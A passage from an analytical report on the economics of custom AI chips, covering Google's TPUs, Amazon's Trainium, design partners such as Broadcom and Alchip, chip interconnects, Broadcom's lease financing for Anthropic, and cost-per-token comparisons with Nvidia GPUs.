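Google now tries to reduce this risk by adapting existing designs. The two TPUs it announced in November 2026 are modified versions of chips it had introduced in April, according to *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026). Google had previously released new processors every two years. It also uses its Gemini models and a layout program called AlphaChip to do in hours some design work that used to take weeks. Nvidia is specialising as well, and has used technology from the chip company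 Groq in hardware for inference, so custom chips are no longer the only ones designed closely around particular tasks.

### A stronger hand with Nvidia

A buyer with a working alternative can refuse a high price. Once a company has paid for development, the most it should pay for a GPU is c/r, the cost of doing the same work on its own chips. With the figures above, that is $15,000/0.8 = $18,750, a little over half of Nvidia's assumed price of $35,000. If r were 0.5, the company would pay up to $30,000 and have much less bargaining power.

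For a very large buyer, a small discount on GPUs can cover the whole cost of developing a custom chip. Suppose a company buys 500,000 GPUs at $35,000 each, for $17.5 billion. A 3% price cut saves $525 million, slightly more than the development cost of the custom chip in the example.

A larger discount would make the custom chip less worthwhile. If Nvidia cut its price by 30%, to $24,500, the break-even volume at an r of 0.8 would rise from 38,500 chips to about 109,000. The cloud company would still be better off, but more of its gain would come from cheaper GPUs. If it abandoned its chip, it would weaken the threat that made those GPUs cheaper.

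In the best-known estimate of such a gain, Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its fleet of Nvidia GPUs before it had used any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* describes the saving as a negotiated discount, but Patel and colleagues treat Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI as a rebate on the GPUs that OpenAI would buy.

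Public figures give nearly the same result. The planned $100 billion for 10 gigawatts of systems is $10 billion per gigawatt. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by NewStreet Research, a Wall Street firm, that each $10 billion invested would lead to $35 billion of GPU purchases or lease payments. The investment would therefore equal about 29% of that spending.

This calculation counts all of Nvidia's money as a saving, although OpenAI was to give up shares in return. If Nvidia paid $10 billion for shares that others valued at $8 billion, the real discount would be $2 billion on $35 billion of GPUs, or about 6%. The discount would reach the full 30% only if the shares were worth nothing.

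The estimate also assumes that Nvidia would invest the full $100 billion, which it did not. In March 2026 Huang said that investing that much was "probably not in the cards", citing OpenAI's plans to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion, about 9% of the $350 billion that NewStreet's ratio implies for 10 gigawatts. By Patel and colleagues' method, OpenAI could therefore have saved at most about 9% through the investment, although Nvidia's later guarantee for the Ohio data centre also had some value.

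The TPU may explain little of even that smaller saving. Nvidia also had to consider OpenAI's agreements with AMD and Broadcom, and had its own reasons to help a customer that was short of cash. If the TPU improved OpenAI's terms, Google, not OpenAI, had paid to develop it. The estimate is better evidence that competition helps Nvidia's customers than that each of them needs its own chip. As TPUs become easier to buy, a company such as Microsoft can threaten to switch to them even if its own design fails.

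Nvidia also cannot easily offer an investment of this kind to a hyperscaler. According to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview, Patel said that Meta could not get the same arrangement because it is a very large public company, and that this was one reason Meta was seriously interested in TPUs. Nvidia would have to offer Meta an ordinary discount, which would lower Nvidia's gross margin. That margin has stayed near 75%, so Nvidia has probably not given large discounts to many of its biggest customers. It has little need to while accelerators are scarce, because another buyer will take any GPU that one customer refuses.

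### Google's TPU

Google has the most advanced of these programmes. It introduced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, and announced two more on November 9, for release in 2027. The TPU 8tx, intended for banks and government agencies, keeps data and model weights encrypted while the chip works on them. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, doubling their computing power and memory, so that a model can handle requests of a million tokens (word fragments). Google had never before announced four TPUs in a year, according to *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

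Google says it has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Most of its outside TPU business used to be cloud rental. In April 2026 it announced that it would sell complete systems to some customers for their own data centres, and it made the first deliveries in the second quarter. By the third quarter, TPU sales were contributing to its cloud revenue growth, and Google expected a marked increase in 2027.

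Anthropic's first large order for Google's Ironwood chips combined a purchase with a rental contract. Patel and colleagues valued the 400,000 chips that Anthropic bought at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each, and the rental of another 600,000 at $42 billion, or $70,000 each. At their estimated rate of $1.60 an hour, $70,000 rents one chip for five years. Rental brings in far more revenue per chip, but Google must supply the building, power and staff. They also estimated that Google would earn a better operating margin on the rental contract than cloud companies earn on most large GPU rentals, because those companies pay Nvidia's markup before adding their own.

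Anthropic has since agreed to buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031, according to regulatory filings that Kitson cites. He also names Meta and Apple as TPU customers.

On October 27, Oracle (2026) announced that it plans to rent out Google's TPUs from 2027. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) reports that deployment will expand over several years, but the companies gave no capacity or price. According to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026), the chips will keep Google's links and optical switches, and Oracle will use its own network to connect them to the rest of its data centres. If this works, TPU customers will no longer depend entirely on Google's cloud.

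OpenAI's purchase is much less certain. The Information based *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* on one unnamed person and could not learn the terms. Both companies declined to comment, according to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

Google may soon produce more chips than Nvidia, according to an analyst cited in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026). The article adds that Google might need Intel's factories to do it. Google could pass Nvidia in units and still produce less computing power if its chips are less powerful. For now, customers have reserved all of Google's TPU stock.

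### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's chip business passed an annual run rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was more than doubling each year, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, as well as its AI chips.

Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, has also said that the business would bring in about $50 billion a year if Amazon sold its chips outright, including to AWS. This larger figure includes the value of chips that Amazon uses itself. TechSpot calculates that revenue could reach $100 billion by the time the first outside customers receive chips, assuming the current growth rate continues. Most of that would still come from chips for Amazon's own cloud.

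Amazon plans to start selling Trainium outside AWS in late 2027, shipping ready-to-use systems to customers' data centres. Jassy expects this to become a multibillion-dollar business. Amazon's engineers are testing the chips in buildings that AWS did not design and with other companies' network equipment. Peter DeSantis, who runs the chip business, told Bloomberg that the main difficulty would be getting enough capacity from TSMC.

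Amazon prepared for this step a year earlier, in December 2025, by moving Annapurna Labs, its chip unit, out of AWS and into a separate organisation under DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, write that Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account, which makes it easier to run as a seller of chips. At its annual conference in December 2026 Amazon also introduced Trainium3SR, a version for producing text with very little delay.

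To attract customers without specialist engineers, Amazon has built a tool that automatically converts PyTorch programs into Trainium instructions. A second tool gives experts detailed control over memory and the order of operations. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have each committed billions of dollars to Trainium, need that control. The start-up Reactor is a better guide for smaller companies. It began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and a large group of AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips.

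### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft has had more trouble with its own chips. It announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, but the next one, Maia 200, slipped from 2025 to January 2026. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues described the programme as "struggling" and argued that without a strong chip of its own, Microsoft's cloud business would have to settle for mediocre returns from renting out other companies' hardware.

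Meta gave up on an early inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small-scale trial and ordered Nvidia GPUs instead. It later used its Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips for the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements. This work suits a custom design because it is steady and well understood. Meta has continued to use other chips for language models.

Meta's experience with the TPU also shows that poor software can drive customers away from a chip that is already available. Some of Meta's researchers rented TPUs from 2020 to 2023 and ran PyTorch on them through a Google add-on. The add-on was unpleasant to use, few teams adopted it, and Meta's management cancelled the contracts, according to Patel and colleagues. They write that Google later began rebuilding its PyTorch support mainly to win Meta back.

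OpenAI developed an inference chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom and planned to start using it in late 2026. Richard Ho, who leads the chip team, previously worked on the TPU. OpenAI said in August that Jalapeño ran some open models 1.5 times faster than competing chips. Oracle plans to offer it in its cloud. But OpenAI's reported interest in TPUs suggests that it does not expect its own chip to meet all its needs soon.

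The formula assumes a chip that works and arrives on time, so cancellations do not disprove the economic argument. But they do show that Google's results are a poor guide to what a newcomer should expect. Google has been deploying TPUs since 2015 and has its own models to test them on, and Amazon had years of experience with simpler chips before it made Trainium.

### When a custom chip becomes a merchant chip

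A cloud company that sells its chips to others takes on many of the burdens it avoided when it designed them only for itself. Its own engineers can manage with incomplete manuals and ask the designers for help, but customers expect full documentation, quick repairs and software that runs models the designers have never seen. Much of Nvidia's margin pays for this work, so the objection is that Google and Amazon will have to spend as Nvidia does and charge accordingly.

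Google's first year of direct sales gives the objection some support. In late 2025 it had not published the code of its TPU compiler, and customers could not find out why their programs failed. The hardware was also awkward to install because Google's racks are about three times the standard width and its cooling equipment came from suppliers that had sold only to Google. TBPN Digest reports Patel's view that some buyers would need new buildings and that only about ten companies had the skill to be customers.

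The number of customers has since grown to nearly 100, but that total includes companies that only rent TPUs through the cloud. Google has also improved its software. In October 2026 it published the code of TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs on TPUs without a rewrite. This should help smaller customers most, since a lab like Anthropic can write its own routines.

When chips are scarce, outside sales also compete with the cloud company's own use. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the company gains $13,000 by using a chip in place of GPUs, but only $10,000 by selling it for $25,000. An outsider whose engineers reach an r of just 0.6 would pay at most $21,000, leaving the company a gain of at most $6,000. The company would therefore do better to keep its chips while they are scarce.

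Google may still have good reason to sell, because electricity has limited it more than chips have. It saves no money on chips it lacks the power to run, and buyers such as Anthropic bring their own power and buildings. Google made a similar point about the Oracle agreement when it said that demand for AI computing exceeds what any one cloud provider can house. Amazon's position is harder to explain this way, since DeSantis names chip supply as its main limit, and any Trainium chip it sells to outside buyers could otherwise have gone to AWS.

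The largest buyers of a cloud company's chips are often its competitors too. Anthropic and OpenAI build models that compete with Google's Gemini, and Google cannot use the chips it supplies to them to train its own models. According to TBPN Digest, Google's cloud team wants to publish software tools that would attract TPU customers, while the Gemini team would rather keep its advantages private. Nvidia can sell to every lab and arouse less suspicion because competing with them is not its main business. Google has had to offer reassurance. When it invested in Anthropic, it accepted no voting rights and a 15% limit on its stake.

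Selling chips to outsiders spreads the cost of development over more chips, and each new customer finds faults and writes software that others can use. Nvidia built its position this way. Xie and colleagues expect Amazon to succeed by undercutting the "huge markups" of existing merchant sellers, and quote its founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying "your margin is my opportunity." But if Nvidia lowered its prices, Amazon would still save on chips for its own data centres but might earn very little on those it sold.

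## The case that suppliers profit whoever designs the chip

People who favour the suppliers argue that when Google or Amazon replaces a GPU with its own chip, part of Nvidia's profit moves to the firms that help make it. TSMC and the memory makers earn money either way, while Broadcom gains when a lab leaves Nvidia. A GPU cluster may bring Broadcom only some orders for network equipment, but a TPU cluster also brings it orders for the processors.

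A supplier can charge more when it is harder to replace. A cloud company that has learned to do without Nvidia might also learn to do without Broadcom, or at least find a cheaper firm to do the same work.

### From a customer's design to finished racks

Broadcom supplies the TPU's physical layout, high-speed links, power management and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. OpenAI and Broadcom divide the work on OpenAI's chip in the same way.

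A design partner receives the chip's logic as code. Design software translates the code into a list of small standard circuits, and the partner's engineers decide where to place each one and how to wire them together. Timing is a large part of the difficulty. In a chip that runs at a billion steps a second, a signal has a billionth of a second to leave one storage cell, pass through the logic and reach the next. If a wire is too long, the engineers have to move the circuits closer together or give the signal two steps to arrive, and either change can disturb other paths. Newer factories make thinner wires, which slow signals down and make timing harder. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes wires spaced little more than 20 nanometres apart in N3P, the TSMC process that Amazon chose for Trainium3.

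The chip also needs circuits to send data to other chips. Inside a chip, data travels on thousands of parallel wires, but there is room for far fewer connections at the edge. A SerDes (serialiser-deserialiser) combines data from many slow wires onto one very fast link, and a matching circuit at the other end separates it again. Trainium3 uses 144 of these links to reach its neighbours. Each carries 64 billion bits a second in each direction, which adds up to about 1.2 terabytes a second each way. At such speeds the signal arrives weak and distorted, and the receiver has to reconstruct it. Engineers must adapt these circuits to each new manufacturing process, and few companies do it well. Broadcom has its own designs. Amazon licenses the ones in Trainium3 from Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software and ready-made circuits.

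Next, the engineers design the package. They work out how power and signals will reach the dies and memory stacks, and how the unit will stay flat as it heats up. Amazon uses a cheaper form of CoWoS for Trainium, with copper wiring in a layer of polymer instead of silicon. Marvell, an American chip company, was Amazon's partner for Trainium2 and had trouble designing this layer. Alchip, a Taiwanese design firm, had to help produce one that worked.

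When the layout is complete, the partner sends it to the foundry, which makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuits. An error found after that can require new masks and delay the chip by months. The partner also prepares the tests. Engineers test each die while it is still on the wafer, to avoid attaching good memory to a faulty die, and test the unit again after packaging.

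Someone then has to buy wafers, memory and packaging capacity, often long in advance. Broadcom does this for the TPU. It may also deliver complete racks, as it did with the 400,000 Ironwood chips that Anthropic bought. In April 2026, Broadcom agreed to supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation racks through 2031, as Pattanaik reported in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026).

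### Who buys the wafers

Amazon's Trainium3 shows how a customer can keep more of the profit by buying components itself. Amazon's engineers design the chip's logic, and Alchip does the physical layout and the package. The chip has two sets of masks. Alchip owns one, called Anita, and buys the components for those chips from TSMC. Amazon's Annapurna unit owns the other, called Mariana, and buys the components directly. Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both, but Patel and colleagues expect it to receive less revenue from Mariana, which accounts for most of the chips.

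The previous break-even example assumed that each extra custom chip costs $15,000. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a full-service partner spends $10,000 of this on wafers, memory and packaging and keeps $5,000. If the customer buys the components itself and pays the partner a fee of $2,000 a chip, its cost falls to $12,000 a chip, which saves $3 billion on a million chips. The customer also needs only 31,250 chips to recover its development cost, down from about 38,500.

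A full-service partner that sets its price as a percentage markup also gains when components become more expensive. In the example, the partner adds 50% to what it pays. If the memory for each chip costs $1,000 more, the customer pays $1,500 more per chip. A customer that buys its own memory pays only the extra $1,000.

The full-service partner can take on the risk of faulty chips in return for its markup. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 dies. If 80% of them work, each good die costs $375; if 60% work, it costs $500. A partner that has promised working chips at a fixed price bears the extra cost, which a customer buying wafers would have to bear itself. Trainium3 carried this risk because defects in TSMC's N3P process were falling more slowly than expected in late 2025. The full-service partner may also have better access to scarce memory and packaging, since it orders for several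 customers at once.

Amazon can do its own buying because it has an experienced chip unit and places very large orders. A newcomer such as OpenAI has more reason to pay for the full service. Patel and colleagues judge that design partners earn much less profit on the Trainium projects than Broadcom does on its contracts.

Meta's agreement with Broadcom covers several generations of its chips, according to EarningsBeat, a site that summarises company results.

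| Customer and chip | Design partner |
|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, with MediaTek on some versions |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Marvell, with help from Alchip |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Alchip |
| Amazon Trainium4 (in development) | Alchip for the physical layout, with other firms involved |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom |

### How second partners push prices down

Broadcom used to have all of Google's TPU design business. In March 2025 The Information reported that Google would also work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. Google chose MediaTek because it had close ties to TSMC and charged less per chip than Broadcom, according to TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Teams Up with MediaTek for 7th-Gen TPU* (2025). TechNode's *Google partners with MediaTek for next-gen TPU, shifting orders from Broadcom* (2025) cites an estimate by the research firm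 Omdia that Google spent $6 billion to $9 billion on developing and making TPUs in 2024. Even a 10% saving on that would have been $600 million to $900 million a year, and Google has ordered far more chips since.

Google first gave MediaTek the less demanding parts of the TPU. *Ironwood chetyorka* describes MediaTek as handling input and output circuits and coordination with TSMC, while Broadcom continued to develop the high-performance cores. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* reports that MediaTek has since won the exclusive order for Triggerfish, a TPU due in 2027 that would handle both training and inference. MediaTek has never confirmed that it works on the TPU, and accounts differ on which earlier versions it worked on. Its chief executive said in July 2026 that the company's first custom AI chip would enter mass production in the fourth quarter,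 so MediaTek probably had only a limited part in the TPUs already in use.

In August 2026 Google added Marvell as a supplier. TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race* puts Marvell's possible revenue at about $120 billion through its 2033 fiscal year. Marvell gave Google an option to acquire a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, about 10% of that revenue. The option works like a rebate. If Google has to pay for the shares, the rebate is less than 10%, because Google gains only the difference between their value and the price it pays. Analysts also think AMD may help design one of the tenth-generation TPUs, but neither Google nor AMD has confirmed it.

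A customer cannot easily change partners halfway through designing a chip, because the layout depends on the partner's own link circuits and a new partner would have to redo much of the work. Customers therefore make partners compete before each generation, or give them different versions of the same generation. Paying for two designs costs more at first, but if the extra design costs $200 million and the competition takes $1,000 off the price of each chip, the customer recovers the money after 200,000 chips. Google and Amazon order enough chips to do this, but a company that needs 50,000 does not.

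Amazon held such a contest for Trainium3. Marvell proposed putting the input and output circuits on a separate small die, or chiplet, and lost to Alchip. Patel and colleagues attribute the loss to Marvell's poor work on Trainium2, which took far too long to develop.

Broadcom acknowledged in June 2026 that a major customer was looking for other suppliers. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, said that Google was adding partners faster than expected, but he saw the Marvell agreement more as a sign of a growing market than as a direct threat to Broadcom. If Broadcom's share of TPU work fell from all to half while the number of TPUs tripled, Broadcom would still sell 50% more chips, though perhaps at a lower margin. The competition shifts profit from Broadcom to Google, MediaTek and Marvell.

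### Links within a group of accelerators

Suppliers also earn money from the networks that connect the chips. Accelerators need very fast links within a group so several chips can share one step of a calculation. A slower network between groups carries the rest of the traffic. Trainium3's links within a group carry about 1.2 terabytes a second per chip. Most Trainium3 racks give each chip only 25 gigabytes a second to reach other groups, about one forty-sixth as much.

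Google calls the direct links between its TPUs the inter-chip interconnect (ICI). SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium2 specifications overview* explains that Trainium2 also has direct links, whereas Nvidia's NVLink connects all the GPUs in a group through switches. Direct links need fewer switches but make some messages travel further. The chips in a TPU rack form a cube with four along each side and the ends joined, so a message needs at most two steps in each of three directions, or six in all. In a group of 4,096 TPUs, with 16 along each side, a message can need up to 24 steps.

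Longer routes matter most for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each word fragment to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other at short notice. Amazon added switches to Trainium3 mainly for these models. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack already used switches, and Amazon's larger design joins 144 chips across two racks.

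Google's direct links allow much larger groups of chips, which it arranges with optical circuit switches. An ordinary network switch converts light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet and forwards it. Google's optical switch just connects one incoming fibre to one outgoing fibre until an operator changes the setting. It adds less delay, uses less power and can carry faster signals when Google upgrades the equipment at either end. Google can also bypass a broken rack and connect a working one from elsewhere in the building.

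Connecting the largest group, of 9,216 Ironwood chips, takes 48 of these switches. Each of the 144 racks has 96 optical connections, 16 on each of the cube's six faces. That makes 13,824 connections across all the racks, and each switch has 288 ports. In late 2025 customers could use groups of up to 2,048 chips. Patel and colleagues note that very large groups are less useful because they are more likely to contain a fault.

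Google's inter-chip interconnect (ICI) comes only with TPUs, whether the customer gets them from Google or from Broadcom. A TPU owner cannot add another company's accelerator to a group of TPUs linked this way. If its engineers have arranged a model to run across thousands of directly linked chips, switching to another seller also means rearranging the model for smaller groups. Nvidia creates a similar dependence with NVLink, since a customer that wants to expand a group of GPUs must also buy Nvidia's switches.

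### NVLink Fusion, UALink and Ethernet

Nvidia now lets other designers connect their chips to its network through a programme called NVLink Fusion. Nvidia supplies a chiplet that designers build into their own packages so that their chips can use its switches. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* puts the limit at 72 accelerators per group. Amazon plans to use NVLink Fusion in a version of Trainium4 that will fit Nvidia's standard racks. Amazon could then use the same floor space, power supply and cooling for Trainium and GPUs.

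This programme makes Nvidia a supplier for the custom chips that compete with its GPUs. Patel and colleagues think Amazon got good terms and will probably not pay Nvidia's usual margin. Nvidia has reason to accept less, because it would earn nothing on Trainium4's links if Amazon chose another network, and because a data centre full of NVLink equipment is easier to fill with GPUs later.

Amazon is developing another version of Trainium4 around UALink, an open standard for links within a group. Any company can design chips or switches to the standard, so a buyer can ask several makers for prices. AMD plans to use a form of UALink that runs over Ethernet. Developing two versions also protects Amazon against delay. The NVLink chiplet requires extra testing, and Patel and colleagues expect most of the Nvidia engineers with the right skills to be busy with Nvidia's own next system.

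An open standard gives a buyer little bargaining power until someone sells good products for it. Amazon therefore plans to start Trainium3 with switches for PCIe, the standard that connects components inside ordinary computers. The first switches have 160 lanes because larger ones were hard to get. Amazon intends to move to 320-lane switches and later to UALink. Designing a rack that accepts all three kinds of switch takes more work, but it lets Amazon start early and change suppliers as better parts appear.

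To connect groups of chips, most buyers can use Ethernet, the standard used in offices and ordinary data centres. Broadcom sells the chips inside many of the fastest Ethernet switches, and companies such as Arista build and sell the complete switches. Nvidia competes with both. Of these networks, Ethernet locks buyers in the least because equipment from different makers can work together, although buyers still have to test the combination and may depend on one maker's management software. Google has built its own network between groups, which also uses optical switches and can join about 147,000 Ironwood chips.

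Networking made up nearly 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in mid-2026, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects about 30% in the long run, according to MarketBeat. The networking business gives Broadcom some protection if Google moves more TPU design to MediaTek, because the new chips will still need a network. Broadcom can also sell networking to GPU owners, at least where Nvidia has not already sold them a network with the racks.

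### Broadcom as lessor and lender

Broadcom has taken on a much larger role with Anthropic by agreeing to lease it chips and potentially lend it money. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, later showed that it had committed $125.2 billion to lease TPU capacity for five years and that Broadcom had agreed to finance up to $42 billion of this, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

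An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Anthropic can cover part of the fee by issuing Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, so Broadcom extends credit without handing over any cash. If the 20 fees were equal, each would be about $6.3 billion, and the notes could cover the equivalent of nearly seven. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

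Anthropic does not pay this interest in cash either. Each quarter Broadcom adds it to the amount owed, then charges interest on the larger sum. A $1 billion note at 9% grows by 2.25% a quarter, so Anthropic would owe $1.093 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five if the note were still unpaid. At 13% it would owe about $1.90 billion after five years. The arrangement saves cash while Anthropic is growing quickly but makes the chips considerably more expensive.

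The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom may come to own part of its customer. Some of the conversion prices are secret, which makes the option hard to value. Broadcom can bring in another investor to provide the money. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before its IPO, so the $42 billion is an upper limit that it may never reach.

Broadcom has some protection. Anthropic placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. If Anthropic misses certain payments or breaks other terms, a large part of the lease could become due at once, and Anthropic could not then freely use the notes to pay. Anthropic also warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest", because the same company supplies its hardware and finances it. Owing that company tens of billions of dollars will make it harder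 for Anthropic to bargain over the price of the next chips.

Outside investors will buy much of the equipment. In the first of two large transactions, funds managed by Apollo, Blackstone and several banks committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A new company borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which lowers the interest rate, and that investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this support.

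A larger deal followed on October 26, 2026, when Blackstone and three banks announced $63 billion for Broadcom's accelerators and network equipment. About $43.5 billion (69%) is senior debt, which the borrower must repay before its other loans, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the company's part as "residual value support" equal to the senior debt. In a simple version of such support, if Anthropic stopped paying while the senior lenders were still owed $20 billion, and the equipment sold for only $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion.

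If these chips keep their value and Anthropic pays its rent, Broadcom will have sold a great deal of equipment at little extra cost. Otherwise, it could lose some of its profit from the sale. Broadcom's support for the Apollo transaction is capped at $29 billion, according to its filings. Adding the $43.5 billion and the $42 billion of notes brings the maximum to about $115 billion, slightly above Nvidia's $105 billion ceiling in Ohio. These sums may overlap, however, because they all depend on Anthropic's rent.

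Broadcom's support covers a larger share of the financing than the 25% of collateral that Nvidia offered to insure for its six investment partners. This fits Jensen Huang's argument that lenders trust GPUs more because other customers can use them. But Broadcom's lenders also rely on a single tenant, and they might have asked for the same support if Anthropic had been leasing GPUs.

The risk is large for Broadcom because Anthropic is expected to be its biggest AI computing customer in 2027. In spring 2026, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would receive $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027, more than a third of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 fiscal year. The rating agency Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but has warned that the risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time.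 EarningsBeat reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, says that Nvidia is using its finances to support sales and "Broadcom is having to follow suit." If he is right, custom-chip suppliers can take some of Nvidia's profit, but they may also have to take on some of the lending that helps produce it.

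### Whether customers can learn the work

The main objection to betting on design partners is that their customers keep getting better at designing chips. Nvidia already does its own physical design, so there is no technical reason another large company could not. Amazon buys most of Trainium3's components itself, and Google uses AI to speed up its design work. A partner paid mainly for layout, such as Alchip, seems especially vulnerable.

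However, customers have been slow to bring all of the design work in-house. Amazon bought Annapurna in 2015, but it still relies on Alchip for Trainium3 and has chosen Alchip to lead the physical design of both versions of Trainium4. Google had used TPUs for more than ten years when it signed Broadcom in April 2026 to work on future generations of the chip. When Google wanted lower prices, it brought in MediaTek and Marvell and left much of the work outside the company. Marvell lost Trainium3 but later won work from Google, so even a partner that performs badly can find another customer.

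Customers probably keep paying design partners more because they fear delays than because engineers are expensive to hire. A customer that buys its own components and pays its partner $2,000 a chip could save $2 billion a year in fees on a million chips by doing the work itself, or $1.5 billion if the extra engineers and tools cost $500 million. But each chip also saves it $16,000 compared with buying GPUs, so a six-month delay, or 500,000 missing chips, would cost it $8 billion. Doing the work itself would pay only if this raised the chance of such a delay by less than about 19 percentage points. A company with little experience of high-speed links might not want to take that risk, though Marvell's trouble with Trainium2 shows that hiring a specialist does not remove it.

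Once a customer's engineers have completed one chip layout without serious trouble, doing the next one themselves adds less risk, while the supplier's fees grow with the number of chips. Google and Amazon could therefore take over layout and purchasing well before they replace Broadcom's link circuits and switch chips. Many customers fund Broadcom's improvements to those products, and Broadcom can sell them to a company that no longer needs its help with the rest of the chip.

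## Whether custom chips do the same work for less

Designing a chip pays off for a cloud company only if the chip does a job more cheaply than a GPU would. Outsiders have only recently been able to check this on current chips. SemiAnalysis published test results for Google's Ironwood in September 2026 and for Amazon's Trainium3 in November. Both chips beat Nvidia's Blackwell generation on cost in most of these tests, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the assumed hourly cost of each chip. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, appears to be ahead of both.

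### Peak speed and useful speed

A chip's advertised peak speed is its number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each completes per step and by the steps per second, or clock speed. Nvidia and AMD use the highest clock speed the chip can reach, even if it can hold that speed only briefly before it draws too much power and slows down. Patel and colleagues report that in tests of large matrix multiplications, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their peak, Blackwell chips 70% to 80%, and AMD's MI300 series 50% to 70%. Real programs reach a smaller share because the chips also wait for memory and for each other. Google sold no TPUs to outsiders until recently, so it had less reason to exaggerate its figures.

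A chip also loses speed when a model's dimensions don't match its hardware. In a language model's attention step, which relates each word to earlier ones, the chip multiplies lists of numbers of a fixed length, which is 128 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Ironwood's systolic arrays are 256 cells wide, so the lists fill half the width and the compiler pads the rest with zeros. This limits the chip to at most 50% of its peak in this step. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a length of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that GPUs lose almost nothing at either length because they multiply in smaller blocks.

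Patel and colleagues used a cost model in November 2025 to estimate that Google saves 44% by using its own Ironwood chip instead of Nvidia's GB200. Google's customers would save at most about 30%, because the model adds an assumed profit for Google to their cost. Compared with the GB300, a later version with more memory, they would save up to about 41%. These figures don't measure the work the chips do. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower than the GB200's, so customers would save at most about 22% per unit of peak speed.

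The model gives a much larger saving for training, but Patel and colleagues also assumed that Anthropic would reach 40% of Ironwood's peak speed and only 30% of a GB300's. At $1.60 an hour for each rented TPU, Anthropic would then pay about 52% less for useful arithmetic. It would save about 36% if it reached 30% on both chips, and nothing if it reached only 19% on Ironwood. So nearly a third of the estimated saving comes from assuming that Anthropic's engineers can use a TPU more fully than a GPU.

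### From hourly cost to cost per token

For inference, a buyer can avoid peak speeds altogether and measure how many tokens a chip processes:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

In the fastest run that Ibarra and colleagues report, an Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens a second, or about 33.7 million an hour. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that the chip costs Google $1.03 an hour, which works out at about $0.03 per million tokens. A company that buys the chip also pays Google's margin, and the published ratios imply that its cost is about $1.21 an hour, or $0.036 per million tokens.

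These prices are much lower than what labs charge for a model's answers, partly because they cover input tokens as well as output tokens. Each request in the test had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A chip can process many input tokens at once, but it generates output tokens one at a time.

The cost per token also depends on how quickly each user wants an answer. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but one read can serve many users. Serving more users at once lowers the cost of each token but slows every answer. Which of two chips is cheaper can therefore depend on the speed required.

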